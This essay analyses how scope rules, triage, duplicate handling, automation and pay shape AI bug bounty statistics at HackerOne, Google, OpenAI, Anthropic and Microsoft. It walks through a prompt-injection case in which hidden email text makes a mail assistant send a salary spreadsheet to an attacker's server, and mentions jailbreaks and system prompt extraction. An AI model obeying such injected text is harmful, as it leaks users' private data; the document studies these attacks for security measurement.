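Totals can differ widely depending on whether the rules accept reports of leaked system prompts. HackerOne reported that valid reports of these leaks rose 557% over two years. Microsoft's classification marks system prompt extraction as "Not in scope", so under that rule Microsoft would count none, however many of its products leak their prompts.

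### One email under three policies

For example, suppose an employee uses an assistant that can read her mail and open her files. An attacker sends her an email with hidden text that tells the assistant to find the salary spreadsheet and copy its contents into a web address on the attacker's server. When she asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant follows the hidden text and opens the address, which sends the spreadsheet's contents to the attacker without her clicking anything. A researcher reproduces the attack between two of his own accounts, and it works on most attempts.

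If the assistant is OpenAI's, the company's safety bounty covers this finding under "Third party prompt injection and data exfiltration". OpenAI would have one more valid report, and anyone sorting its reports by cause would file it under prompt injection.

The main categories in Google's AI program depend on what happened to the victim. If the assistant is Google's, the finding belongs under theft of sensitive data, because the spreadsheet left her account. A breakdown of Google's reports by category would therefore count it as a data theft and not as a prompt injection.

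If the assistant is Anthropic's, the result depends on how staff describe the cause. They could decide that the model responded badly to some text, which is an issue of "model content and responses" and out of scope, or that the software has a flaw because it should have asked the employee before sending a file anywhere. Anthropic already draws a similar line for Claude Code, its programming assistant. It accepts reports of commands that run without the user's permission when Claude Code should have asked for it. If the user has switched on automatic acceptance of edits, Anthropic treats the consequences of those edits as the user's responsibility.

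The same email can therefore be counted as a prompt injection, a data disclosure, or neither. Small changes to the attack can also change its classification. Microsoft would rate this attack Critical, or Important if the employee had to click a link first. If the hidden text had only made the summary false, Microsoft would treat it as a content issue.

Researchers have some influence over how their findings are labeled on a platform. Piao and colleagues note that HackerOne and Bugcrowd have both added OWASP's categories for language models to the lists that researchers choose from when they submit. The salary spreadsheet fits "prompt injection" and "sensitive information disclosure" equally well. HackerOne's 2025 edition showed a 540% rise for prompt injection and a 152% rise for sensitive information disclosure, and part of that gap could come from how researchers tend to choose between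 the two labels.

### Why vendors exclude model behaviour, and the objections

Piao and colleagues recorded the reasons vendors give in their policies for excluding AI findings. Vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact eight times, expected model behaviour seven times, poor reproducibility five times, low risk four times and the impossibility of a patch twice.

The argument that a patch is impossible has only two mentions but gets more attention because OpenAI and Google have both made it at length. According to Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often part of how a feature works. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* applies this to jailbreaks, saying that any model may have infinitely many and that stopping them all "may be completely infeasible". Piao and colleagues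 find this worrying because it means vendors are selling products that, by their own account, they can't directly fix.

The argument also doesn't distinguish the findings that vendors exclude from those they accept. Prompt injection through an email depends on the same weakness in the model, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all accept it when it harms somebody. They can accept it because engineers can change something outside the model, as the furniture retailer's engineers did when they repaired the order lookup without changing the chatbot. OpenAI comes close to stating this test in its safety bounty, which will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they have a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

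Vendors also argue that a jailbreak has no victim other than the user who typed it. Google writes that jailbreaks typically affect "a user's own session", which makes their impact hard to judge. Microsoft's top ratings for prompt injection require harm to another user. In a comparison that favours the vendors, Piao and colleagues point out that a spell-checker will improve the grammar of an abusive letter, but nobody could submit that as a bug.

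This is a good reason to exclude a chatbot that a customer has talked into swearing at him. It is weaker when the output could help the user hurt other people, and vendors have conceded this by paying for such cases. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* for a universal jailbreak that could enable misuse of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. OpenAI offered the same amount in its GPT-5 campaign, with $10,000 for a team that needed several prompts to get through the ten questions. Both companies handled the difficulties by defining the target narrowly. A judge can verify that a single prompt unlocks all ten answers, whereas there can be any number of ways to make a model rude.

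Google's third reason is that the feedback button inside a product suits content problems better than a bug report does. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, direct researchers to that button because it captures metadata about the conversation. According to Google's review of its first year, even a clear video may not be enough for staff to reproduce a problem, because closely related models can respond differently to the same input and tuning can make a problem disappear and return. Eight of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied have a similar side channel, such as a form or a safety email address, and none of them pays for reports sent there. These channels may well be the better way to get a content problem fixed, but the reports aren't counted in any bug bounty total.

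Researchers have mainly objected that the rules are too narrow. Google summarized their feedback as "do more", and jailbreaks were the most prominent request. It promised grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, but kept jailbreaks out of scope in the program it launched a year later. According to TechRadar, the two Google employees who announced that program admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear". Piao and colleagues describe the rules across the industry as fragmented and "highly confusing for researchers", and recommend shared standards so that people can predict which findings programs will pay for.

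Another objection is that programs exclude many of the AI failures that become public. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Among 319 incidents involving the vendors in their sample, 26% concerned discrimination or toxic content and 15% concerned misinformation, the kinds of output that programs most often refuse. The comparison is rough, because the database relies heavily on press coverage and journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a quietly repaired data leak. Still, it means that a low number of reports about harmful output is weak evidence that such output is rare.

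### What other vendors' policies accept

The five large vendors are not typical. Of the 264 companies in the comparison, 96 had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 48 mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies. The table shows how many of the policies that took a position accepted or excluded certain findings.

| Finding | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share that accept it |
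|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The counts are so small that one policy change would move some of the percentages by ten points or more. Elsewhere in the paper, Piao and colleagues give 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, which don't match their own counts. The ordering is more reliable than the exact percentages. Vendors nearly always accept findings that their policies describe as security breaches, such as access to someone else's data, and often refuse findings that the policies describe in terms of what the model produced.

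The sample covers companies with AI products listed by Gartner, a market research firm. It leaves out businesses, such as the furniture retailer, whose website chatbots run on another company's model. HackerOne's customers probably include many such businesses, so the acceptance shares can't be applied directly to its totals.

Piao and colleagues found 49 AI vendors that host their policies on a platform but don't mention AI in them. Researchers can still choose an AI category when they submit to these vendors, but have no assurance that the vendor will accept the report. Programs like these may make up many of the roughly 500 that HackerOne seems to have included in its 2025 count because they had received a valid AI report, not because AI was in their scope.

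### How exclusions change the mix of reports

Programs reject model-specific flaws more often than conventional ones, so model-specific flaws make up a smaller share of valid reports than of all the flaws researchers found.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose researchers find 100 jailbreaks and 100 cases of unauthorized data access, and send each finding to a vendor picked at random from those with a rule about that type. Based on the counts above, the vendors would accept all 100 data-access reports and about 27 of the jailbreaks. Jailbreaks would then be half of the findings but only 21% of the valid reports (27 of 127). Someone who saw only the valid reports would conclude that unauthorized data access was almost four times as common as jailbreaks.

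In practice the gap is likely to be larger. Researchers read a program's policy before testing, and many won't look for flaws the vendor has excluded. They test what is in scope instead, so the excluded flaws are missing from the submissions as well as from the valid reports. An acceptance rate, which compares the two, therefore doesn't reflect them.

The effect also applies to HackerOne's split between AI security and AI safety reports. The 35% share for safety in the 2025 edition depends on how many of HackerOne's customers accept safety reports. If half of those customers stopped accepting them, the share would fall even if the products' output stayed the same.

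### How a wider scope produces a jump

Widening a scope can cause a temporary jump in valid reports. Suppose researchers find ten ways a year to make a vendor's assistant leak data through an injected email. While the vendor excludes prompt injection, it counts none of them, and researchers save 15 of these findings in the hope that the rules will change. When the vendor starts accepting them, it receives the 15 old findings and ten new ones, so it reports 25 that year. The next year it reports ten, although the assistant has been equally easy to attack throughout.

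A rule that changes partway through a reporting year can also raise the next year's total. OpenAI's safety bounty opened on 25 March 2026, so a total for the year to the end of June 2026 would include 98 days of it, and a total for the following year would include all 365. If OpenAI received and accepted reports at a constant rate, the second total would be 3.7 times the first, a rise of about 270%.

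Such changes were common in the years the HackerOne figures cover. Piao and colleagues traced 205 AI-related policy changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. Additions to what a program accepts made up 38% of the changes, and new exclusions 19%. The researchers counted 15 cases in 2024 of a vendor including AI vulnerabilities for the first time, and seven more companies addressed them for the first time between January and August 2025. HackerOne's 2025 edition covers July 2024 to June 2025, which overlaps both periods.

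HackerOne's figures are consistent with scope driving much of the growth. In the 2025 edition, as Williams also reports, the number of counted programs grew faster than valid AI reports, so the average number of reports per program fell by about 16% (3.10 / 3.70 ≈ 0.84). Some of the fall comes from HackerOne's definition, since programs that entered the count with a single report pulled the average down. The lower average doesn't mean that products became safer, but anyone who cites the 210% as a sign that AI products were getting worse has to explain why programs accepted fewer reports on average.

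### Google's totals before and after its rule changes

Google has published enough about its AI reports for a partial comparison across two rule changes. The table combines Google's figures with press reports of them.

| Period or event | Reports | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First year of AI rewards, from October 2023 | Over 140 | Over $50,000 |
| Live event on language models, in Google's review of 2024 | 35 | Over $87,000 |
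| Invited AI event in Tokyo, April 2025 | Over 70 | Over $400,000 |
| New AI program, October to December 2025 | — | $350,000 or $390,000 |
| All AI rewards, 2025 | — | $890,000 |

The first rule change is the clearer example of rules affecting report counts. Google published criteria for AI findings in October 2023 and received more than 140 reports within about a year. That total reflects researchers' response to the new offer rather than a sudden increase in flaws. It also counts all submissions, of which about one in six, or roughly 23, led the product team to make a change. Google described that rate as similar to the one across its other programs. Google (2025) later put the total at over 150 reports, with the same ratio.

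The second change came on 6 October 2025, when Google moved AI issues out of the Abuse VRP and into the new program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Part of any rise in the new program's totals is therefore a transfer from the Abuse VRP, whose totals should fall by the same amount. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that the Abuse VRP paid $482,000 in "non-AI rewards" for the year, a label that makes sense only because Google had split the two.

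In less than three months, the new program paid roughly seven times what Google had paid for AI reports in the whole first year, excluding the live event. This rise can't be traced to any one cause, because Google clarified its scope, set new reward amounts and held a live event in Mexico City that month with AI among its targets, and it had also released new models since 2023. Jailbreaks stayed out of scope throughout. A rise in payments also isn't necessarily a rise in reports. heise online's *Google*, a summary of the year's figures, gives report counts for the cloud program (1,774) and the open-source program (192) but only sums of money for the AI program.

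Payment totals are also a poor substitute for the missing report counts. Payments averaged about $360 per report received in the first year and about $5,700 at the Tokyo event, some 16 times as much. Estimating the number of Tokyo reports from the payments and the first year's average would give more than 1,100.

Sources give different payment figures. For the new program's first months, heise online gives $390,000 and TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000. SecurityWeek attributes the whole $890,000 to the AI program, which started only in October. Infosecurity Magazine reports that researchers had earned over $430,000 for AI flaws by the launch, but the payments listed for the first year and the two live events total more than $530,000. Google may have left some event payments out of the lower figure. Report counts for the Tokyo event also differ.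 Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes "70+ reports filed", while heise online and TechRadar describe 70 valid reports. If Google's wording is exact, the number of valid reports could be lower.

Some AI flaws also appear in the totals of other programs. Google's Chrome program now has its own reward categories for AI features. SecurityWeek lists weaknesses in the Android version of Gemini under the Android program, and heise online describes some of them as logic errors that let people bypass the lock screen. Anyone using Google's figures to estimate how many AI flaws are conventional would miss these without also checking the Android and Chrome reports.

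### Finding the rules for a given period

To check a figure, a reader needs the policy that applied during the reporting period, which may differ from the current page. HackerOne keeps dated versions of its customers' policies. Anthropic's record, for example, shows three edits within four minutes on 7 May 2026, as the company closed its disclosure program. For vendors that run their own programs, anybody can retrieve old copies from the Internet Archive, as Piao and colleagues did.

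Dates given to old copies of a policy can be wrong. Piao and colleagues date the first policy to accept prompt injection, at the software company Asana, to June 2020 in one passage and March 2020 in another. Both dates are more than two years before the release of ChatGPT and the public discussion of prompt injection that followed, so the entry needs checking against the archived page before anyone relies on it.

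Outsiders cannot check the rules of every program behind a platform's total. The platform can largely solve this by reporting growth only for programs that had AI in scope, under the same rules, in both years. If HackerOne's valid AI reports had grown 210% across that fixed group, new programs and wider scopes could not explain the rise. HackerOne has the records to calculate this figure but has not published it.

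## Accounting for duplicate and rejected reports

Even across a fixed group of programs with fixed rules, growth in valid reports depends on triage, because the number of valid reports is the number of submissions multiplied by the acceptance rate. Suppose researchers send 1,000 AI submissions in each of two years, each about a different flaw. If staff accept 10% in the first year and 25% in the second, valid reports rise by 150%, from 100 to 250, even though the products haven't changed.

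HackerOne's 210% rise in valid AI reports, a factor of 3.10, is consistent with very different growth in AI submissions. If the acceptance rate for those submissions rose from 10% to 25%, submissions grew by 24% (3.10 / 2.5 = 1.24). If the acceptance rate halved, submissions grew 6.2-fold (3.10 / 0.5 = 6.2).

### HackerOne's acceptance rate in 2026

In April 2026 HackerOne announced that submissions had grown 76% in a year and reached a record in March. It had confirmed about 25% of findings as exploitable, "a rate that has held steady". In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* that spring, Sprague said the extra reports weren't "AI slop" (worthless machine-written text) because the share that turned into valid findings hadn't dropped.

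By November, according to the figures she gave Help Net Security, submissions had reached 2.8 times their January 2025 level and valid reports 1.9 times, so the valid share had fallen by about a third (1.9 / 2.8 ≈ 0.68). If it started at 25%, it was now about 17%. She said that most of the other reports were duplicates, informative, out of scope or spam, and that a growing share was still waiting for the researcher to send more information or for the program to decide.

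Those undecided reports could account for part of the fall in the acceptance rate. If January 2025 brought 100 submissions and programs accepted 25, the later month would have brought 280, with about 48 accepted so far. If 90 of those 280 were still undecided, programs would have accepted 48 of the 190 they had decided, which is still about 25%. The acceptance rate among decided reports could be unchanged, but only if nearly a third of that month's submissions were undecided. Sprague didn't say how large the undecided share was.

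HackerOne's annual totals suggest that the valid share was already falling in the spring. Suppose valid reports from July 2025 to January 2026 matched the previous year's level, and submissions from February to June 2026 were 76% above it. If the acceptance rate had held, valid reports for the year would have risen by about 32%, but they rose by about 9%. If that whole increase came in the last five months, valid reports in those months were about 21% above the previous year's level, and the acceptance rate was about a third lower (1.21 / 1.76 ≈ 0.69). This estimate is rough because it ignores seasonal variation and reports still undecided at the end of June, but it agrees with Sprague's November figures better than with HackerOne's April statement.

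HackerOne has also published a more optimistic account. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee (2026), the company's head of operations, reports that submissions in the third quarter of 2026 were up 130% from a year earlier and that the "signal-to-noise ratio" was improving, but he gives no figure for the ratio. Both accounts can be true if the valid share dropped sharply early in the year and recovered a little after the summer. HackerOne's product page *Hai Triage* states that 60–80% of submissions are invalid.

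None of these figures separates AI-written reports from human-written ones, and Sprague had no reliable split. Lee's timeline calls January 2026 the "human-only submission era" and dates AI-driven volume from February, but that can't be literally right, since HackerOne had counted more than 560 valid reports from hackbots in the year to June 2025. The open-source project curl was also struggling with AI-written reports well before February 2026.

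### One product with three acceptance rates

curl is a free tool and code library for moving data over networks, with perhaps thirty billion installations by the estimate of its founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure*. It isn't an AI product, and the flaws in it are conventional. It is useful here because Stenberg has published its acceptance rate for years, so readers can follow the triage of one product through the arrival of AI-written reports.

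| Period | Where curl took reports | Paid | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | HackerOne | Yes | About 15% (73 of 477) |
| 2025 | HackerOne | Yes | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | GitHub | No | Not published |
| March and April 2026 | HackerOne | No | 15–16% |
| November 2026, one AI scan | GitHub | No | 11% (5 of 45) |

The first row comes from Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024). He attributed the collapse in 2025 to an "explosion" of AI slop and to poorer reports overall. He suspected that AI had also misled some of the people who sent the poorer reports, but that they hid it better. He also suggested that researchers might have found the easy flaws in the first five years. curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026, as he had announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), and moved its reports to GitHub. GitHub didn't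 suit the team, partly because they couldn't publish invalid reports there or label them as slop for their statistics. In *curl security moves again* (2026), he announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without payment for reports.

According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), slop was no longer a problem, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the confirmed share was back at 15–16%. Almost every report now showed signs of AI use, so AI use coincided with a confirmed share below 5% in one year and above 15% in the next. According to *New problem*, Stenberg told the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen that the main cause was better tools and that HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" that could explain the change.

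Twice the submissions at three times the acceptance rate means about six times as many valid reports. curl's other figures are consistent with this. The bounty had produced 73 confirmed vulnerabilities by October 2024 and 87 by January 2026, or about 11 a year between those dates. In May 2026 Stenberg expected the project to publish at least 60 for the year. A program nearly thirty years old is unlikely to have become almost six times as flawed in a few months. The record number of confirmed flaws is also evidence against his earlier suggestion that researchers had used up the easy ones, or at least shows that better tools made many more flaws easy to find.

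The 5% rate for curl in 2025 may not have applied to other programs. HackerOne compared curl with other paid open-source programs, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that curl's submissions had risen sharply over four quarters while theirs stayed flat or fell slightly.

The last row of the table comes from a test that curl asked for. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an Anthropic service that uses AI to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. On 5 November, the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs with no security impact, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining claim described the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

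Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing, and 11% counted as vulnerabilities. curl had also decided to raise its requirements for the lowest severity rating, which Stenberg notes affects the comparison with earlier months. If the maintainers had applied a slightly looser standard and confirmed two more vulnerabilities, the rate would have been 15.6%, in line with the spring.

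The policy curl adopted a few weeks earlier has a larger effect on platform statistics. In the week to 24 October, curl received about ten new reports a day (Stenberg's weekly mail, 24 October). Since 26 October it has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities on its public GitHub page. If such a report still arrives on HackerOne, the team closes it as informative and asks the researcher to resubmit it (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). As of May, every curl vulnerability confirmed in the past few years had been low or medium. If that continues, curl will add almost nothing to HackerOne's count of valid reports while it confirms more vulnerabilities than ever, and anyone who reads "informative" as "no real flaw" will be wrong about most of them.

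### Raised thresholds and changing mixtures

Node.js, a widely used open-source system for running JavaScript on servers, restricted who could submit vulnerability reports. Its team had received over 30 between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026, more than it could handle. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), it first required a score of at least 1.0 on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a researcher's past submissions, but exempted newcomers. On 19 February it ended the exemption, so researchers without a score now have to contact the team through a chat channel. HackerOne's totals may omit valid findings reported that way.

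The team also judges reports more strictly. One maintainer writes in *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) of receiving 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all of them AI-written, usually plus three to five duplicates. The maintainer's threshold for accepting a report is "WAY higher than it used to be" because earlier decisions had let false reports through. Some reports counted as valid in older totals therefore probably weren't real vulnerabilities. Stricter review removes such mistakes but may also reject some real flaws, and both effects lower the count without any change to Node.js.

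Elastic, the maker of the search software Elasticsearch, has the most detailed record of the three. Its HackerOne program used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, but it received over 1,390 in the first half of 2026. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI system for triaging these reports, which its engineers adjusted using more than 3,300 past reports with known outcomes. Elastic doesn't give an overall acceptance rate, but says that rates range from single digits to above 50% depending on the category. For instance, reports of leaked source code or version numbers are common and mostly worthless, since the source code is already public.

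When acceptance rates differ widely between categories, the overall rate can change because the mix of reports changes. Suppose a program accepts 5% of reports in one category and 50% in another. In the first year it receives 800 reports in the first category and 200 in the second, and accepts 140 (40 + 100). The next year it receives 500 of each and accepts 275 (25 + 250). Its acceptance rate nearly doubles, from 14% to 27.5%, although staff apply the same standard in both years.

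About 70% of reports to Elastic fail at the AI system's analysis stage, but this doesn't imply a 30% acceptance rate. HackerOne's AI screens reports before they reach the system, many reports that pass the analysis fail later, and a person makes the final decision. In a test on 764 past reports, the system agreed with the human decision 85% of the time.

Elastic's system uses each category's historical acceptance rate to decide how much evidence to require. This improved its accuracy more than any other change, but it could also repeat past mistakes. If a program had accepted few prompt injection reports because its staff weren't familiar with them, a system tuned on those decisions would require more evidence for the next one. Elastic tries to limit this by never rejecting a report on its category alone.

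### Acceptance rates for AI flaws

All the rates above cover reports of every kind, and the three open-source programs deal mainly with conventional flaws, so applying these rates to prompt injection or harmful output would be a guess. That guess could be far off, since an AI category might fall at either end of Elastic's range.

In the first year that Google paid rewards for reports on its AI products, about 17% of submissions led to a change. The figure comes from one company with its own exclusions, and it predates the surge in AI-written reports. "Led to a change" is also a stricter test than "valid".

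Interpreting a growth figure requires the numbers of AI reports submitted, accepted and still undecided for both years. A stable acceptance rate would mean that submissions, not triage, drove the growth. Submissions may have risen because researchers tested more, which the next section discusses.

### How automation changed the count in 2026

HackerOne changed its triage partway through the period its recent figures cover. According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, an AI agent reviews each new report, usually within 5 to 15 minutes. It then passes the report to the validation team, queues it for a human analyst, or acts on its own by asking for more information or closing the report as duplicate, informative, spam or not applicable. A copy of this documentation from 4 June 2026 already describes automatic closure, so HackerOne had introduced it before the year covered by its 2026 edition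 ended on 30 June. Lee dates the large increase in automatic closures to July through September, in the following reporting year. By November, agents were processing close to 50% of all submissions.

Lee writes that agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simple cases, and that a report goes back to a person if the researcher comments on it. If he is right, automatic closures may hardly affect the number of valid reports, but even a low error rate can matter when agents close thousands of reports. Suppose 10,000 submissions arrive, 1,700 of them valid, and agents close 5,000. If 2% of those closures are wrong and nobody objects, 100 of the 1,700 valid reports, or about 6%, go uncounted. Inexperienced researchers are probably the least likely to object.

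Identity checks affect the acceptance rate more directly. Since the summer, researchers have had to verify their identity before submitting to a bug bounty on HackerOne, while unpaid disclosure programs remain open to everyone. Suppose a group of bounties would have received 1,000 submissions, 170 of them valid, and the checks prevent 300 submissions, 10 of them valid. The programs would then accept 160 of 700, so the acceptance rate would rise from 17% to 23% and the number of valid reports would fall by 6%, even though the products and their flaws had not changed. Some of the missing reports may also go to the unpaid programs, raising their totals.

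A comparison of the year to June 2026 with the year to June 2027 will therefore reflect at least two changes in procedure as well as any change in the products. HackerOne could separate these effects by publishing results for unpaid programs, where the identity checks don't apply, alongside results for bounty programs.

HackerOne also sells customers a tool that has a similar purpose but works differently. HackerOne's *Agentic Signal Enrichment* explains that the tool only recommends an outcome, which a person must approve. For some kinds of flaw it also tries to reproduce the attack in a browser, but only if the attack works without logging in. It couldn't test the furniture retailer's chatbot if customers had to sign in to ask about orders. The supported kinds include cross-site scripting and "injection-type vulnerabilities", but it is unclear whether that phrase covers prompt injection.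 If it doesn't, staff may confirm conventional flaws sooner than AI flaws, leaving more of the AI reports undecided when HackerOne totals the year.

### When two prompt injections are the same flaw

Duplicates reduce the acceptance rate even when every submission is accurate. If 100 flaws exist and three researchers report each one, programs receive 300 correct reports and accept 100. AI tools make duplicates more common because many people run similar tools on the same software. Lee mentions more duplicates in programs that include open-source code, and Stenberg and the maintainer of HAProxy have each received reports of the same flaw several days in a row.

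Staff must decide which reports describe the same flaw, and the reports themselves may look nothing alike. HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* notes that researchers who find the same vulnerability rarely describe it with matching language, structure or evidence. Every company has its own test for a match:

- HackerOne compares the type of vulnerability, the exact target, the method of attack and the root cause, and weighs them together. Two reports of the same type on different endpoints (addresses where software accepts requests) are not duplicates.
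- Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* ties rewards to the places where programmers have to change the code, so one faulty function that affects many pages earns a single reward.
- At the software company Splunk, according to Nitu, in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, a duplicate must share both the root cause and the affected operation, and staff need positive proof before they close a report as one.

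These tests were designed for conventional software, where an engineer can usually point to the faulty line of code. With prompt injection, an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways. The mail assistant in the previous section copied a salary spreadsheet to an attacker's server. Suppose that in one month researchers send its vendor 40 working attacks, all worded differently. Ten are in emails, ten in calendar invitations, ten in shared documents and ten on web pages. In all 40, the assistant opens a web address containing the stolen data without asking the user.

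| What the vendor treats as one flaw | Valid reports | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Each wording | 40 | 0 |
| Each entry point | 4 | 36 |
| The missing request for permission | 1 | 39 |

HackerOne's comparison of targets favours a count of four, although its comparison of attack methods might separate some of the wordings too. Splunk's rule gives a count of one. Under Bugcrowd's rule, the count depends on how many places the repair changes. It is one if engineers add a single request for permission, and four if they build a separate filter for each kind of content. A vendor that counted by entry point one year and by wording the next would report a tenfold rise from identical submissions.

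Counting flaws by root cause is difficult because a root cause can be defined more or less broadly. The model's inability to reliably tell instructions from data explains all 40 attacks, but it also explains prompt injections against every other product built on such a model, and nobody would call all of those a single flaw. The missing request for permission is a more useful answer because one vendor can fix it. A vendor that can't identify a fix of that kind has no clear basis for deciding how many flaws it has.

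The timing of fixes also changes the total. HackerOne's *Report States* allows several submissions resolved by one fix to be closed as duplicates, but it requires a new report when a researcher gets around an earlier fix. Suppose five researchers each find a different wording that exploits the same flaw. If all five reports arrive before the vendor responds, the vendor may accept one and close four as duplicates. If the vendor instead blocks each wording as it arrives and the next researcher gets past the block, each report counts as new and the vendor can accept all five. A vendor that blocks one wording at a time can therefore accumulate more valid reports than one that does nothing or one that fixes the underlying flaw.

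Merging reports can shrink a total just as much. In *Feedback on Duplicate Report Merging and Fair Bounty Consideration for High-Effort Findings*, a post on Elastic's forum, a researcher complains that Elastic merged more than 55 reports into one. This is only the researcher's account, and Elastic may have had good reason to merge them. But a published total would include one report where another program's might include more than 55. HackerOne advises programs that receive several reports of one systemic problem to pay for the value of the information rather than the number of reports, but this doesn't settle how many of those reports a statistician should count.

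### Estimating the flaws that nobody reported

Unlike counts of valid reports, duplicates help indicate how many flaws are left to find. The more often independent researchers find the same flaws, the fewer probably remain.

Suppose two teams test the same assistant without contact. The first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, of which six are on the first team's list. The second team therefore found six of the first team's 20 flaws, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the flaws in the assistant, its 15 are 30% of the total, and the total is 50:

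20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together the teams found 29 different flaws (20 + 15 − 6), so about 21 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond the same way, by marking some fish and checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, the estimate is sensitive to chance. If the teams had shared five flaws instead of six, the estimated total would be 60, and with seven it would be 43.

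Estimating the total number of flaws from the overlap between two teams' findings assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is almost never true of software. Suppose an assistant has 102 flaws, of which 12 are easy to find and 90 are hard. The first team finds 10 easy ones and 10 hard ones, and the second finds 6 easy ones and 9 hard ones. On average, they would share five easy flaws (10 × 6 / 12) and one hard flaw (10 × 9 / 90) by chance. With six flaws in common, the estimate is 50 (20 × 15 / 6), about half the true number. The easy flaws produce most of the overlap, which makes the teams seem to have found a larger share of the total than they have. The estimate therefore usually comes out too low, and a reader should treat it as closer to a minimum.

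The estimate can also be too high. If one team tests mainly email and the other mainly shared documents, their findings will overlap little even if few flaws exist. A narrow definition of a duplicate also raises the estimate, to 150 if the teams compare exact wordings and so recognize only two of their six matches.

Shared tools lower the estimate. Two researchers who run the same AI model on the same product will tend to find the same flaws, so their findings aren't independent. If they report 18 flaws each and 17 match, the estimated total is 19, even if the product has a hundred more flaws of a kind that the model misses. Repeated reports also don't mean a product is nearly free of flaws. In the spring of 2026, curl's maintainers were already seeing the same flaw reported on successive days, yet a single scan that November gave them 41 more problems to fix.

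## Accounting for pay and researchers' choice of targets

Bug bounty researchers choose which products to test and are paid only when a program accepts a finding, so they have good reason to work where they expect to earn the most per hour. The number of valid reports about a product therefore depends on how much attention researchers give it as well as on how many flaws it has.

### Expected reward per hour

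The expected reward for a period of testing is three quantities multiplied together:

expected reward = chance of finding a flaw × chance of being first and accepted × bounty

Suppose a researcher has ten hours to spend on the furniture retailer's bug bounty program. She can test the login page, which hundreds of people have already examined, or the chatbot, which the retailer has just added to the program's scope. The last column shows the chatbot a year later, after many others have tested it.

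| | Login page | Chatbot, first month | Chatbot, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a flaw in ten hours | 2% | 30% | 15% |
| Chance of being first and accepted | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Bounty | $5,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected reward | $50 | $180 | $30 |
| Expected reward per hour | $5 | $18 | $3 |

In the first month she can expect to earn more per hour on the chatbot, although its bounty is a fifth the size of the login page's. If 40 researchers make the same choice, the retailer can expect about seven valid reports on the chatbot (40 × 0.30 × 0.60) and none on the login page, which may still have a flaw that exposes every customer's account. A year later the login page pays more per hour, so researchers have reason to return to it. The retailer could also bring them back immediately by raising the login bounty to $20,000, which would make the expected reward $20 an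 hour. In either case, the number of reports on each target would change even if the code stayed the same.

Few researchers work out such sums, and money is not their only motive. In a survey by the Russian platform Standoff Bug Bounty, 92% of respondents gave payment as a main reason for taking part, 76% learning and 54% reputation, according to CNews' *Итоги года на Standoff Bug Bounty* (2026). *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes professional researchers, who respond to changes in rewards, from incidental ones, who come across a flaw while using a product and report it if the payment is worth the effort. A chatbot probably gets many incidental reports, because a customer can come across a flaw just by typing.

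### What happened when programs cut their bounties

In its 2025 edition, HackerOne examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a program cut its bounties by at least 20%, comparing valid reports in the 12 weeks before and after each cut. Valid reports fell 22% on average and, according to the text, critical ones fell by half. But a panel on the same page labels the 50% as the share of programs where critical submissions declined.

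The study's two charts show medians of 35% and 54%, but HackerOne doesn't explain what they are medians of. They could be the typical program's fall in reports, 35% for all reports and 54% for critical ones. The average fall of 22% would then be smaller because a few programs received more reports after the cut. For example, five programs with changes of −60%, −50%, −35%, −20% and +55% have a median of −35% and an average of −22%. On this reading, a program planning a cut should expect to lose about a third of its reports.

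The medians could also describe the size of the cuts, since the charts plot the change in bounty against the change in reports. In that case, a typical cut of 35% was accompanied by 22% fewer reports, and a typical cut of 54% in critical bounties by about 50% fewer critical reports. That would mean researchers responded less strongly to pay than the other reading implies.

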